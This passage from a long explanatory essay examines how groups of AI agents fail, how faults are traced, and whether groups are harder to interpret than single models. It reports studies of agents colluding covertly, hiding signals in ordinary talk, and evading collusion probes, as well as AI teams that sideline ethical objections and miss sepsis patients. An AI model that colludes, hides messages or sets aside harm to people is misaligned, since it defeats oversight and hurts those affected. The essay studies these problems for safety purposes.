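others. If k is 3 and readers catch half of all errors, the result is 1.5, and after five rounds of hand-offs about eight new agents believe the figure in each round. If readers catch 70%, the result is 0.9 and the mistake tends to die out. Epidemiologists use the same threshold of 1 for diseases. A small improvement in checking can therefore make a large difference, unless all the readers are copies of one model and tend to overlook the same errors.

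Agents don't always check what they receive. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which the later agents turned weak evidence into a confident forecast because none checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial. In another group, pressure to agree silenced a minority that was right.

Yet a hand-off can also help catch a mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An agent may thus be more likely to correct another agent's error than its own, which would be an advantage of groups.

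### What goes wrong most often

The best-known catalogue of such failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems, most of which ran on models from the time of GPT-4o. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, depending on the system. From a close analysis of 150 traces, they derived 14 types of failure in three categories:

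| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | An agent repeats finished steps or doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information or doesn't ask about an unclear message |
| Checking of results | 23.5% | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong result |

The mix-up over units belongs in the second category because D should have asked. But that category covers only about a third of the failures, and an agent working alone can also repeat itself or stop too early. So a large share of group failures have little to do with interaction.

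When Cemri and colleagues changed the agents' roles or the structure of a group, success rates rose by at most 15.6 percentage points. The gain was useful, but most of the failures must have had other causes or needed better repairs. Cemri and colleagues also found that poor checking was common in successful runs, so finding it in a failed run is not enough to show that it caused the failure.

The percentages depend heavily on where researchers look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) presents a newer list of 65 types of fault, based on earlier research and on problems developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 63% of the GitHub cases were of types missing from Cemri and colleagues' list, perhaps because many arose while people were building and maintaining the systems. The older list is still more detailed about coordination. Neither list shows how often the agents of late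 2026 fail, because the models have improved so much.

### Naming the agent and the step

Finding out what went wrong in a particular run takes more than a list of common failures. Engineers have to identify which agent caused the failure and at which step, a task called failure attribution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how Zhang and colleagues tested AI methods for this in 2025. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

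The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Methods from 2026 are much better at finding it, mainly because they track how information moves between steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, mark suspicious steps, and trace the effects of each.

In one failed run, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but another mistook the eleventh film for the tenth, so the final answer was five films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified the misreading as the source of the failure, rather than the search before it or the wrong total after it.

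On Who&When, DeFA found the right agent in 72.3% of the runs and the exact step in 52.7%. The same model scored 62.5% and 17.9% when it read the whole trace and answered directly, so most of the improvement on steps came from the method rather than a better model. The difference on steps almost disappears if an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct (71.7% against 68.5%), so the simple approach is nearly as good for an engineer who only needs to know roughly where in the log to look.

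In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) use a model to judge whether the receiving agent in each important hand-off used the information faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an earlier one or repaired it. This matters when one agent makes a mistake and later agents only repeat it. In one such case, a program correctly found that the two birthplaces of American presidents farthest from each other were Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent reported them as Honolulu and Quincy.

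Scores in 2026 still vary enormously from test to test:

| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, hand-crafted part | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Planted errors, same agent system | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | Planted errors, several systems | 85.4% | 80.3% |

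The planted errors come from *Who&When Pro*, which replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts a mistake. Researchers therefore know for certain where the error is in each of its 12,326 runs. But an inserted mistake may be easier to spot than a natural one, and many of the runs are short. On planted errors in one system, Guo and colleagues found the right step in 78.8% of the runs with four to seven agent steps, but in only 56.1% of the longer ones. Scores around 80% are therefore a poor guide to how well errors can be traced in long runs that failed without a planted mistake.

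Better models help more with finding the faulty agent than with finding the faulty step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly asked recent models to identify both in logs from Who&When. On the longer logs, which averaged 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time, but no model found the right step more than 39.3% of the time (11 of 28 runs). They also found that smaller models often contain more information about the faulty step internally than appears in their answers.

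*SAFARI* reports that some traces are now too long for any model to read at once, so it gives a model tools to search them piece by piece. A group of 1,200 agents, like the one OpenAI had to investigate in July 2026, leaves far more to read than the 29-step logs in these tests.

### What a fuller record adds

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a developer can't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures from these logs. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records, including the agents' instructions, inputs and settings, and a way to rerun the agents.

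The complete records raised the share of correctly identified steps from 17% to 30%. Also letting the method rerun the agents from suspected steps raised it only to 33%. This is a strong argument for recording inputs, but even with complete records and reruns, the method identified the wrong step about two thirds of the time.

One of the three systems was a single agent with tools, and the other two were groups. With complete records and reruns, the method found the faulty step in 34% of the single agent's failures and in 33% of the groups'. The single agent's sample had only 44 failures, and the agent worked on different tasks from the groups. Still, the similarity suggests that long records in ordinary language are hard to debug even when one agent wrote them.

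### When there is no single faulty step

The low scores are partly due to the question, which can have more than one reasonable answer. In the case of the missing unit, the decisive step might be C's message, because it came first and a clearer message would have prevented the failure. It might also be D's calculation. Under Chen and colleagues' definition it could even be A's summary, since they blame an agent that was responsible for catching a mistake and didn't. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that a failure can have several plausible explanations and that analysts can reasonably disagree about them.

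If two things go wrong, there may be no decisive step. Suppose C omits the unit and B reports the wrong number of employees. Correcting only one mistake leaves the report wrong, so neither meets the definition of a decisive step. This is probably common in large groups. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several labels because causes can interact.

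Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the failures independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. AI judges agree much less. In *Executable Prefix Values*, three judges based on different models all gave the same answer for only 3 of 57 runs. Judges running on GPT-6 almost always reported a mistake in failed runs, but they also reported one in 8 of 10 successful runs.

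The same researchers also tested some of the blamed steps by restarting the agent from different points in a run and estimating its chance of success from each. If a step caused the failure, the chance should drop there. They found no drop at 9 of the 12 tested steps that a model had blamed, or at 5 of the 10 that a person had blamed. The samples are small, and a slight drop is easy to miss. But the results cast doubt on the benchmarks as well as the methods, because a high score may only mean that a method's answers match the experts' guesses.

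### Changing something and checking that it worked

Pakhomov and Nijkamp think that an explanation of a failure should have to pass an experiment in which an engineer restarts the agents from the same saved state, changes only the suspected cause, and checks whether they behave differently. They cite a study of agents in a repeated game where players can cooperate or cheat. One model cooperated 6.9% of the time after a long history of play. When the researchers replaced most of that history with invented rounds of cooperation, it cooperated 97.4% of the time. This is much better evidence that the history mattered than an AI judge's opinion of the transcript would be.

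Even when the engineer knows the cause, the repair can fail because the agents have adapted to the fault. D may have noticed that C's figures looked too small and written itself a note to multiply them by 1,000. The engineer, unaware of the note, instructs C to convert everything to dollars. The repair works with a fresh copy of D, but in the real group D multiplies the corrected figure and reports revenue of $500 billion. The engineer therefore has to test the repair on agents that have the notes and habits the group has built up.

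Randomness also makes it hard to confirm a repair. If the original failure occurred in one run out of ten, 20 successful runs in a row would happen 12% of the time even if the repair did nothing. It takes 29 successful runs in a row to bring that probability below 5%. If each run takes hours and costs thousands of dollars, a company may not be willing to pay for that much testing.

An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's explanations to rewrite the instructions that agents follow on later tasks. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the usual way of learning from past runs.

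### Accidents and the flash crash

The sociologist Charles Perrow described a similar problem in nuclear power stations and chemical plants. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are "tightly coupled" and whose parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in. At the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a valve was stuck open, but a light made it look closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

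Perrow's critics point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where well-trained crews run dangerous and complicated systems with very few accidents. His theory is still useful for distinguishing groups of agents by how tightly coupled they are. If a person reads the financial report the next morning before anyone acts on it, the group is loosely coupled, and a missing unit is merely embarrassing. If other agents trade shares as soon as the report appears, the group is tightly coupled, and the same mistake could cost a lot of money before anyone reads the report.

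Something like this happened in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and at one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their findings, which traced the start of the crash to a program selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts for a mutual fund company. The program's rules set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs, following their own rules, bought the contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which increased the volume and made the first program sell even faster.

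The report did not settle what caused the crash. CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, denied that the fund's sales were the cause. In 2015, American authorities charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that these had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year, but some economists still doubted that his orders could have caused it. People disagreed about the cause even though investigators could reconstruct most of what happened. The programs had left precise records of prices and times, and were much simpler than AI agents.

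### What made ordinary software manageable

A good objection to this argument is that engineers already keep large websites running, even though a site may consist of hundreds of programs on thousands of computers, with random delays and failures. They give each request a number and record it in every program the request passes through, so they can trace its whole path. They record each program's inputs so that they can replay failures. They also use typed interfaces, which reject messages that lack a required field or contain the wrong kind of value.

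All of these work for agents too, up to a point. A typed interface with a required field for the unit would have prevented the $250 error. It would not have helped in the earlier case where C took last year's revenue from the wrong column, because "480 million dollars" is a valid value. Engineers could define more fields, such as the page and column each number comes from, and have a program check them. But every added rule removes some of the flexibility that agents gain from writing in ordinary language.

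Engineers can trace agents just as they can trace other software, but they learn less from a trace when the parts don't follow fixed rules. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a complete record doesn't by itself establish why a run failed. In ordinary software, an engineer can read the code that produced a wrong output. But D's decision to read 500,000 as dollars isn't in D's code, and D's own explanation may be wrong.

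Replay has a similar limit. An engineer can play back the agents' recorded messages exactly, without using the model, to see what happened. But if the engineer changes one message to see what would have happened instead, the model has to write new replies, and these differ from one attempt to the next. The engineer then has to run each version many times and compare success rates, as in a medical trial.

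The tools work best when one company owns all the agents. It can require typed messages for important numbers, save the agents' notes along with everything else, and make the group pause before it does anything irreversible. AI can do the first reading cheaply. Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing all 1,228 failed runs in their study cost about $1.90. Reruns are much more expensive, so they are best kept for the few steps that look most suspicious. When the agents belong to several companies, an engineer at one of them may not be able to rerun the others' agents.

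## Whether a group is harder to understand than a single model

Faults in a group of agents are hard to trace, but whether the group is harder to understand than a single model depends on which model we compare it with. The financial-report team is harder to understand than agent D alone, since understanding the team requires understanding D and three other agents. But D can't write the report, so in *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo makes a fairer comparison, between a group and a single system that can do as much intellectual work.

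Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligent group is harder to understand than a single superintelligent model, because neither exists. With today's agents, the difference in difficulty may be small. When Chen and colleagues looked for the step that caused a failure, they found it about as often for a single agent as for groups.

### How well anyone understands a single model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. For every fragment of text, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record all of them, but the numbers alone don't show what they stand for. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability team publishes its work, says of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

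In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says his team now takes a more pragmatic approach, working on safety problems where researchers can test their methods with today's models. Such work can be useful without explaining everything a model does.

An equally capable single model would therefore be hard to understand too. Like a group exchanging messages, it would probably leave some readable text in addition to its unreadable numbers, since reasoning models write out their work. Evans and colleagues compare this text to a debate between several people.

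Messages between agents are still better evidence in one way than a single model's written reasoning. If D can't open the company's filing, its calculation has to depend on the figures that C sent, and an engineer can read those figures. A single model can write out one line of reasoning and reach its answer by another, because it can also use activations that never become text. But C's message doesn't show why C chose those figures. To find that out, the engineer still has to study C's neural network.

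### What lies outside the networks

Interpretability tools examine one network at a time, but the explanation for a group's behaviour may not be in any of the networks. For example, a group of agents might always order a shop's winter stock in October because an agent that no longer exists wrote that rule in a shared file after a late delivery. A perfect account of every model in the group would not explain the rule. However, anyone can open the file, whereas in a single model the same habit might be spread over billions of numbers.

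Part of a group's intelligence can also lie in how its members work together. Ngo points out that the structure of a debate helps determine which claims are right. A group can change that structure by itself, so a correct explanation of the group may be wrong a few days later. An explanation of a single network stays correct until someone changes the network, although the model may behave differently when given new input.

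Agents that work together for a long time may also develop a shorthand, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. For example, "checked" might at first mean that an agent has compared a figure with the filing, and later mean only that the file opened without an error. An outsider who reads "checked" in the log will then trust the figure too much, and might be worse off than if they couldn't understand the message at all.

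Ngo suggests limiting how much data agents can exchange, since human language carries far less information than thought does. In a comment on the essay, a reader objects that this could make the messages harder to understand. A tight limit would make agents send only what matters most, but it would also reward them for compressing their messages. Perfectly compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the method, because any remaining pattern could be used to compress them further. A data limit therefore needs a second rule, such as requiring that a model outside the group can understand every message.

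### Messages without words

Agents could also stop writing to each other. When a language model reads a text, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every fragment, a "key" and a "value". The model stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new fragment it writes. To choose the next fragment, it uses the keys to find which earlier fragments matter and then takes in their values.

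Normally, agent A turns its results into text, and agent B reads the text and computes its own cache. In "latent communication", A passes on its internal numbers instead. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a simple version, in which software joins A's cache to the cache of B's instructions, layer by layer, and renumbers the positions so that the two form one sequence. B then continues as if it had already read A's material. This works because a model's next word depends on the contents of its cache, not on the words that produced them. But caches can be joined directly only if both agents run on the same model. Otherwise, an extra program (an "adapter") has to learn to convert one model's numbers into the other's.

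The main attraction is speed, because A doesn't have to write its message out word by word. Text can also leave out useful detail. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports early experiments with models that had read different things. Its method was 8.5 times as fast as communication by text, and exactly correct answers rose by 23%. Its adapters can take up as little as 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for Cache-to-Cache, a well-known method from 2025. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that, in one of its two settings, another method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models.

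Other results are less encouraging. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which latent messages did as well as text but never better. It also cites an audit which found that agents can appear to communicate while the channel carries very little information. *Draft-KV* (2026) therefore checks whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache arrives. If a cache from an unrelated question works just as well, the receiver isn't using the message's content.

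A company can save the caches its agents exchange, but nobody can read them directly. *Draft-KV* partly solves this by training the messages so that a program can reconstruct text from them, though the reconstruction may leave out something the receiving agent uses. A group that communicates through caches loses readable messages, its main advantage over a single model, and an engineer still has to deal with its shared files and changing roles.

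For now, this problem is limited to laboratories. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) notes that the multi-agent systems now in use coordinate only in natural language. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* attributes this to text being "the only representation every model agrees on".

### Services with visible boundaries

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the best-known case that a group could be easier to understand than a single model. Drexler expects superintelligent abilities to come from a large collection of AI services that perform bounded tasks, including developing new services. Even if the networks inside these services remain opaque, Drexler argues, people can understand and control the whole system by watching what passes between the services.

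One argument is that an agent can't pass on information it never received, however it encodes its messages. If agent B has no access to a hospital's patient records, and nobody who has seen them sends it anything, then B can't leak them, even if the agents exchange caches that no person can read.

Drexler also proposes a kind of "mind reading" that requires no knowledge of the networks, only monitoring of the services a system requests. A system that organises food production will call on services for cooking and delivery. If it requests help making a nerve poison that could go into food, a monitor should raise the alarm. People can make more of a system's activity visible by giving it good outside tools during training. A system that always had an efficient calculator has little need to develop its own arithmetic, so its calculations happen where people can see them.

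Today's agents fit this picture only partly. Drexler expected skills far from a system's task to be "reliably absent", so a translation system couldn't steer a vehicle. But agents built on general language models have many skills they don't need for their jobs. An agent that reads company filings may also know a lot of chemistry, so it wouldn't have to ask a suspicious service for help. Limiting such agents' access to files, tools and money still works, but limiting their skills mostly doesn't.

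Groups do have practical advantages that don't depend on narrow skills. An engineer can replace C with a different document reader and see whether the financial report improves, or test D on thousands of calculations with known answers. Nobody can take the part that reads tables out of a single model and put in a better one. Access is also easier to divide in a group. The agent that reads unfamiliar websites doesn't need the password for publishing the report, whereas a single agent doing the whole job needs access to both the websites and the password. Engineers can log tool use in either case, but they can't isolate one part of a single agent's work from what it read during another.

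Drexler also wants independent systems to review each other's work. Independent review is harder when the reviewers share a model and tend to make the same mistakes. He accepts that such measures reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI without solving it, and warns that connected services could start to behave like a single agent without anyone intending it.

Ngo is less sure which kind of system to prefer. A group whose members have different goals may be less single-minded than one powerful system, but competition between the members could still push the group towards dangerous behaviour. A mixture of goals also makes a group harder to predict than a system with one known goal.

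### Reading several networks at once

In 2026, researchers tried to apply interpretability to whole groups of agents, mainly to catch agents secretly working together. They usually used a probe, a simple program that learns from examples to recognise something in a model's activations.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) set up committees of four agents that had to choose between two options. In some runs, two members were told to push the worse option and could plan over a private channel. A probe gave every agent a score, and the researchers tried five ways of using these scores to judge the whole committee. The simplest took the highest score, and another subtracted the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

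They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the committees, detection reached 1.00 for all four models. They then used the same probes on blackjack games in which one agent hid the card count in ordinary table talk and its partner used it to decide how much to bet. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00, but that method differed between models, and a real monitor would have to choose one in advance. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs even after seeing examples.

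The probes did much worse on new kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price. With one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups when limited to false alarms on 1% of honest ones. That figure is rough because the test had only 36 honest runs.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, looked for agents that an attacker had taken over. Their detector averages the activations of agents that are behaving normally and measures how far each agent departs from that average:

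δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

Here h is the agent's activations, μ is the normal average, and δ is zero when h and μ point in the same direction. The detector scored 0.94 when agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when they worked at irregular times, on a scale where 1 means no missed agents and no false alarms. It also did well in groups of 8 to 80 agents. These results are encouraging for large groups of copies, because the copies run on the same network and can share one average. A group that mixes models needs a separate average for each model.

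But a detector can score well without recognising what an agent has decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, point out that in the earlier tests, every colluding agent had received harmful instructions and no honest agent had. They ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, and in some of them they added agents that received the same instruction to collude, along with a note that they had decided to refuse. Their version of Xu and colleagues' detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. The probes had similar trouble:

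| Probe | What it had to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' method | Colluders and refusers | 0.46 |
| Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe | Colluders and refusers | 1.00 |
| The same probe | Colluders and refusers, after removing the instruction from the text | 0.61 |
| A probe trained on agents' free choices | Colluders and refusers, after removing the instruction from the text | 0.73 |
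| Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe | Agents with a collusive goal trained into them and agents trained on honest replies | 0.995 |

The strongest probe evidently relied mostly on the instruction. For the fourth row, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each decide whether to join, so that a probe could learn only from the decision. This probe seems to detect something about an agent's choice. As a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one discussion in a thousand involved collusion, 100,000 discussions would produce about 45 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

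The last row is more promising, because a goal trained into a model doesn't appear in any prompt. But the test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have picked up some other trace of the training.

In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. The best monitor Mohsin and Rahman could build from public positions caught only 5% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. These results weaken the argument that groups are easy to understand because they talk in ordinary language. But the colluders also had a private channel that the monitor couldn't see, and a company that logs every channel would have more evidence.

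Agents may also collude without any instruction. Rose and colleagues had pairs of agents review each other's work, with a software fault that kept them from sending enough information for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion, though it may have been poor judgement. The three detection methods that first reduced each agent to a single score did no better than chance. A method that combined the agents' full activations reached 0.73, which suggests that looking at several networks together can help. On other episodes from the same kind of experiment, Mohsin and Rahman's probe performed at chance, while a simple program that analysed the agents' words reached 0.89 because those agents discussed their collusion openly.

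These experiments show that interpretability can extend beyond one network. But they answer only questions that the researchers chose in advance, and none can explain a group's plan. The false signals also occur in single models. Mohsin and Rahman cite research in which probes for deception responded to a deceptive prompt whether or not the model went on to deceive anyone.

### Which groups would be easier to understand

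A group is probably easier to understand than an equally capable single model if its agents write in ordinary language, keep the same roles and belong to one company that records everything. An engineer can then test each role, follow the messages and use probes on every network. Nobody could read everything that OpenAI's 10,000 agents wrote about the Navier–Stokes problem, but a single model that solved it by reasoning in text might also write far more than anyone could read.

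Much of this advantage disappears when agents change roles. If ten agents can each take any of five roles, there are almost ten million ways to assign them, and testing one arrangement may reveal little about the others. If agents form groups only for as long as a problem lasts, as Evans and colleagues imagine, a group may no longer exist by the time an engineer asks why it made a decision. Saved records would help, but the engineer could no longer test the same group on a new case.

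Having several owners is probably a more serious obstacle, because it can keep anyone from seeing the whole system. The developer of a single model can record everything that happens inside it. Probing a whole group requires access to every agent's activations, which outsiders can't get if an agent runs on a closed model. The agents' messages may also be scattered among companies that don't want to share them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that central oversight of large multi-agent systems may not be possible.

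But a single owner can also replace language with activations most easily. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model can join their caches directly, while agents from different companies still need text. The groups with the most complete records could therefore become the hardest to read. A company could prevent this by keeping its agents' messages in plain language, but if exchanging activations is several times faster, the company would need a strong reason to accept the delay.

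## Why safe agents may form an unsafe group, and how groups might be governed

Even if engineers could read every message in a group of agents, and had found each agent safe, the group might still do harm, because a group can lack a property that all its members have. For example, ten agents can each stay within a $1,000 spending limit and together spend $10,000 that their company doesn't have. That mistake is easy to find by adding up the spending. It is harder to see how a group can reach a decision that its members would have rejected.

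### How a group can decide what its members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have analysed a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three agents must decide whether to release a program without a safety test. They agree that skipping the test would be right only if the program has to be out by Friday (P) and the test would not be finished by then (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
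|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's opinions are consistent, but a group that adopts the majority view on every question accepts each of the two conditions yet denies that both hold.

The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on P and Q and drawing the conclusion from the results, but it then skips the test even though two of its three members opposed skipping it. Or it can vote only on the conclusion and run the test, but then it can't justify its decision, because each reason for skipping the test has majority support. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule, majority or otherwise, can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it allows members any consistent opinions, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way from the members' opinions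 on that question alone.

With a third condition, the group can do something that no member supports. Suppose the customer also has to accept an untested program (R). Agent 1 doubts only R, agent 2 doubts only Q, and agent 3 doubts only P, so all three want to run the test. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so a group that votes on the conditions separately releases the program untested. An orchestrator does this if it puts each question to several agents, takes the majority answer and combines the results. An inspector who asked each agent separately whether it would skip the test would miss the problem, because all three would say no.

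List and Pettit define a group agent as a group organised so that it can hold beliefs and pursue goals of its own, as a well-run company does. The dilemma implies that a group agent's beliefs and goals can't always be those of the majority, and that they depend partly on which questions the group votes on. Tomašev and colleagues expect that AI agents could form group agents too. Not every group qualifies. The agents on Moltbook, for instance, had no procedure for reaching a common view. A group agent also doesn't have to be conscious. Baronchelli points out in *AI: the swarm is here* that a system can learn, remember and solve problems across many parts without any central experience.

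### Three kinds of failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough catalogue of what can go wrong, and it distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete.

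Hammond and colleagues illustrated miscoordination by simulating pairs of AI drivers that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Ordinary models failed in 2 of 40 scenes. When one model had learned the American rule to move right and the other had learned a rule from India to move left, they failed in 31 of 40. Either rule is safe if every driver follows it. The drivers ran on GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, but even a much better driver can't follow another driver's convention without knowing it.

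Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with a test in which agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes collusion in simulated markets, where simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Agents running on language models did the same, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose. In these markets, each agent served its owner well at the customers' expense.

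### What makes failures more likely

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, difficulty making trustworthy commitments, emergent agency, and new security weaknesses.

Network effects can turn small faults into large ones. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite a model tried to answer factual questions from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost on average about 6% of the remaining correct answers, a loss that a tester checking a single rewrite might have accepted.

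The connections can also change. Agents may come to prefer dealing with other agents, which answer faster and may be easier to work with, so people could gradually lose influence over the network. Baronchelli describes a study that offers some evidence of such a preference. When choosing between comparable products or academic papers, AI assistants showed a stronger preference than human judges for those described by a language model.

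Selection pressures work more slowly. Training shapes an agent, but developers and customers also keep some agents and drop others, so the agents that do well by whatever measure people use spread. Hammond and colleagues report a test in which agents played a repeated game of cooperation over several generations, with successful strategies passed on to the next. Groups running on a Claude model cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. The models are old, so their ranking matters less than how differently the same selection process affected them.

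Emergent agency means that a group acquires abilities or goals that its members lack. Hammond and colleagues think it is reasonable to say that a group has a goal if this helps to predict what it will do. A single termite may have no plan for a mound, but an observer can predict a colony's behaviour well by assuming that it is building one. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that each only increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together push users towards certain political views.

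In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no real example of this among advanced AI agents, and it is the only risk factor for which they give no case study. They do cite evidence that models can have a dangerous ability together that none of them has alone. Two models produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts when a would-be attacker divided the work between them, while either model alone did so in less than 3%. But a person planned that combination, so the result shows only that testing models separately can miss what they can do together.

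### The same model alone and in a team

Several experiments have compared how a team of agents behaves with how the same model behaves alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave teams and single agents 12 tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics. In ten of them, a client wanted a consulting proposal, for example on how to raise a regional bank's profits. These ten were based on real cases in which American regulators had taken action against companies. The other two involved writing software, one for recommending news articles and one for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

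With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the business goals better than the single agent but behaved less ethically. An AI judge gave the teams' proposals lower scores against the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also scored the teams lower, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single agent on a scale from 0 to 1. The single agent refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in the AI judge's scores.

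The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers split the work into narrow tasks, and an agent that only had to prepare financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was ethical. Second, when some agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored them and later left them off emails. The final proposal therefore came from the agents with the fewest objections, a form of selection within a single project.

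A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings:

| Setting | Team's ethics deficit with Opus 4.1 | With Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

In the news task, the newer model made the single agent and the team more careful by the same amount. With two of OpenAI's models, Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between the single agent and the team. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both arrangements, so its team's score had less room to fall.

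Better models did not solve the problem in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that gave the sepsis task to still newer models, with one manager and eight programmers. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between meeting the budget and saving lives.

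A company can't predict how a team of agents will behave from how capable its model is, or from how well the team did on another task. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 points with Opus 4.1, and only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In this task, better models seemed to make worse teams. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

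Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. Agents that each wrote one part of the software were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they often treated fixing it as someone else's job. On average across the five models, the single agent's software caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the group's. The difference shrank to 4 points in a comparison that controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

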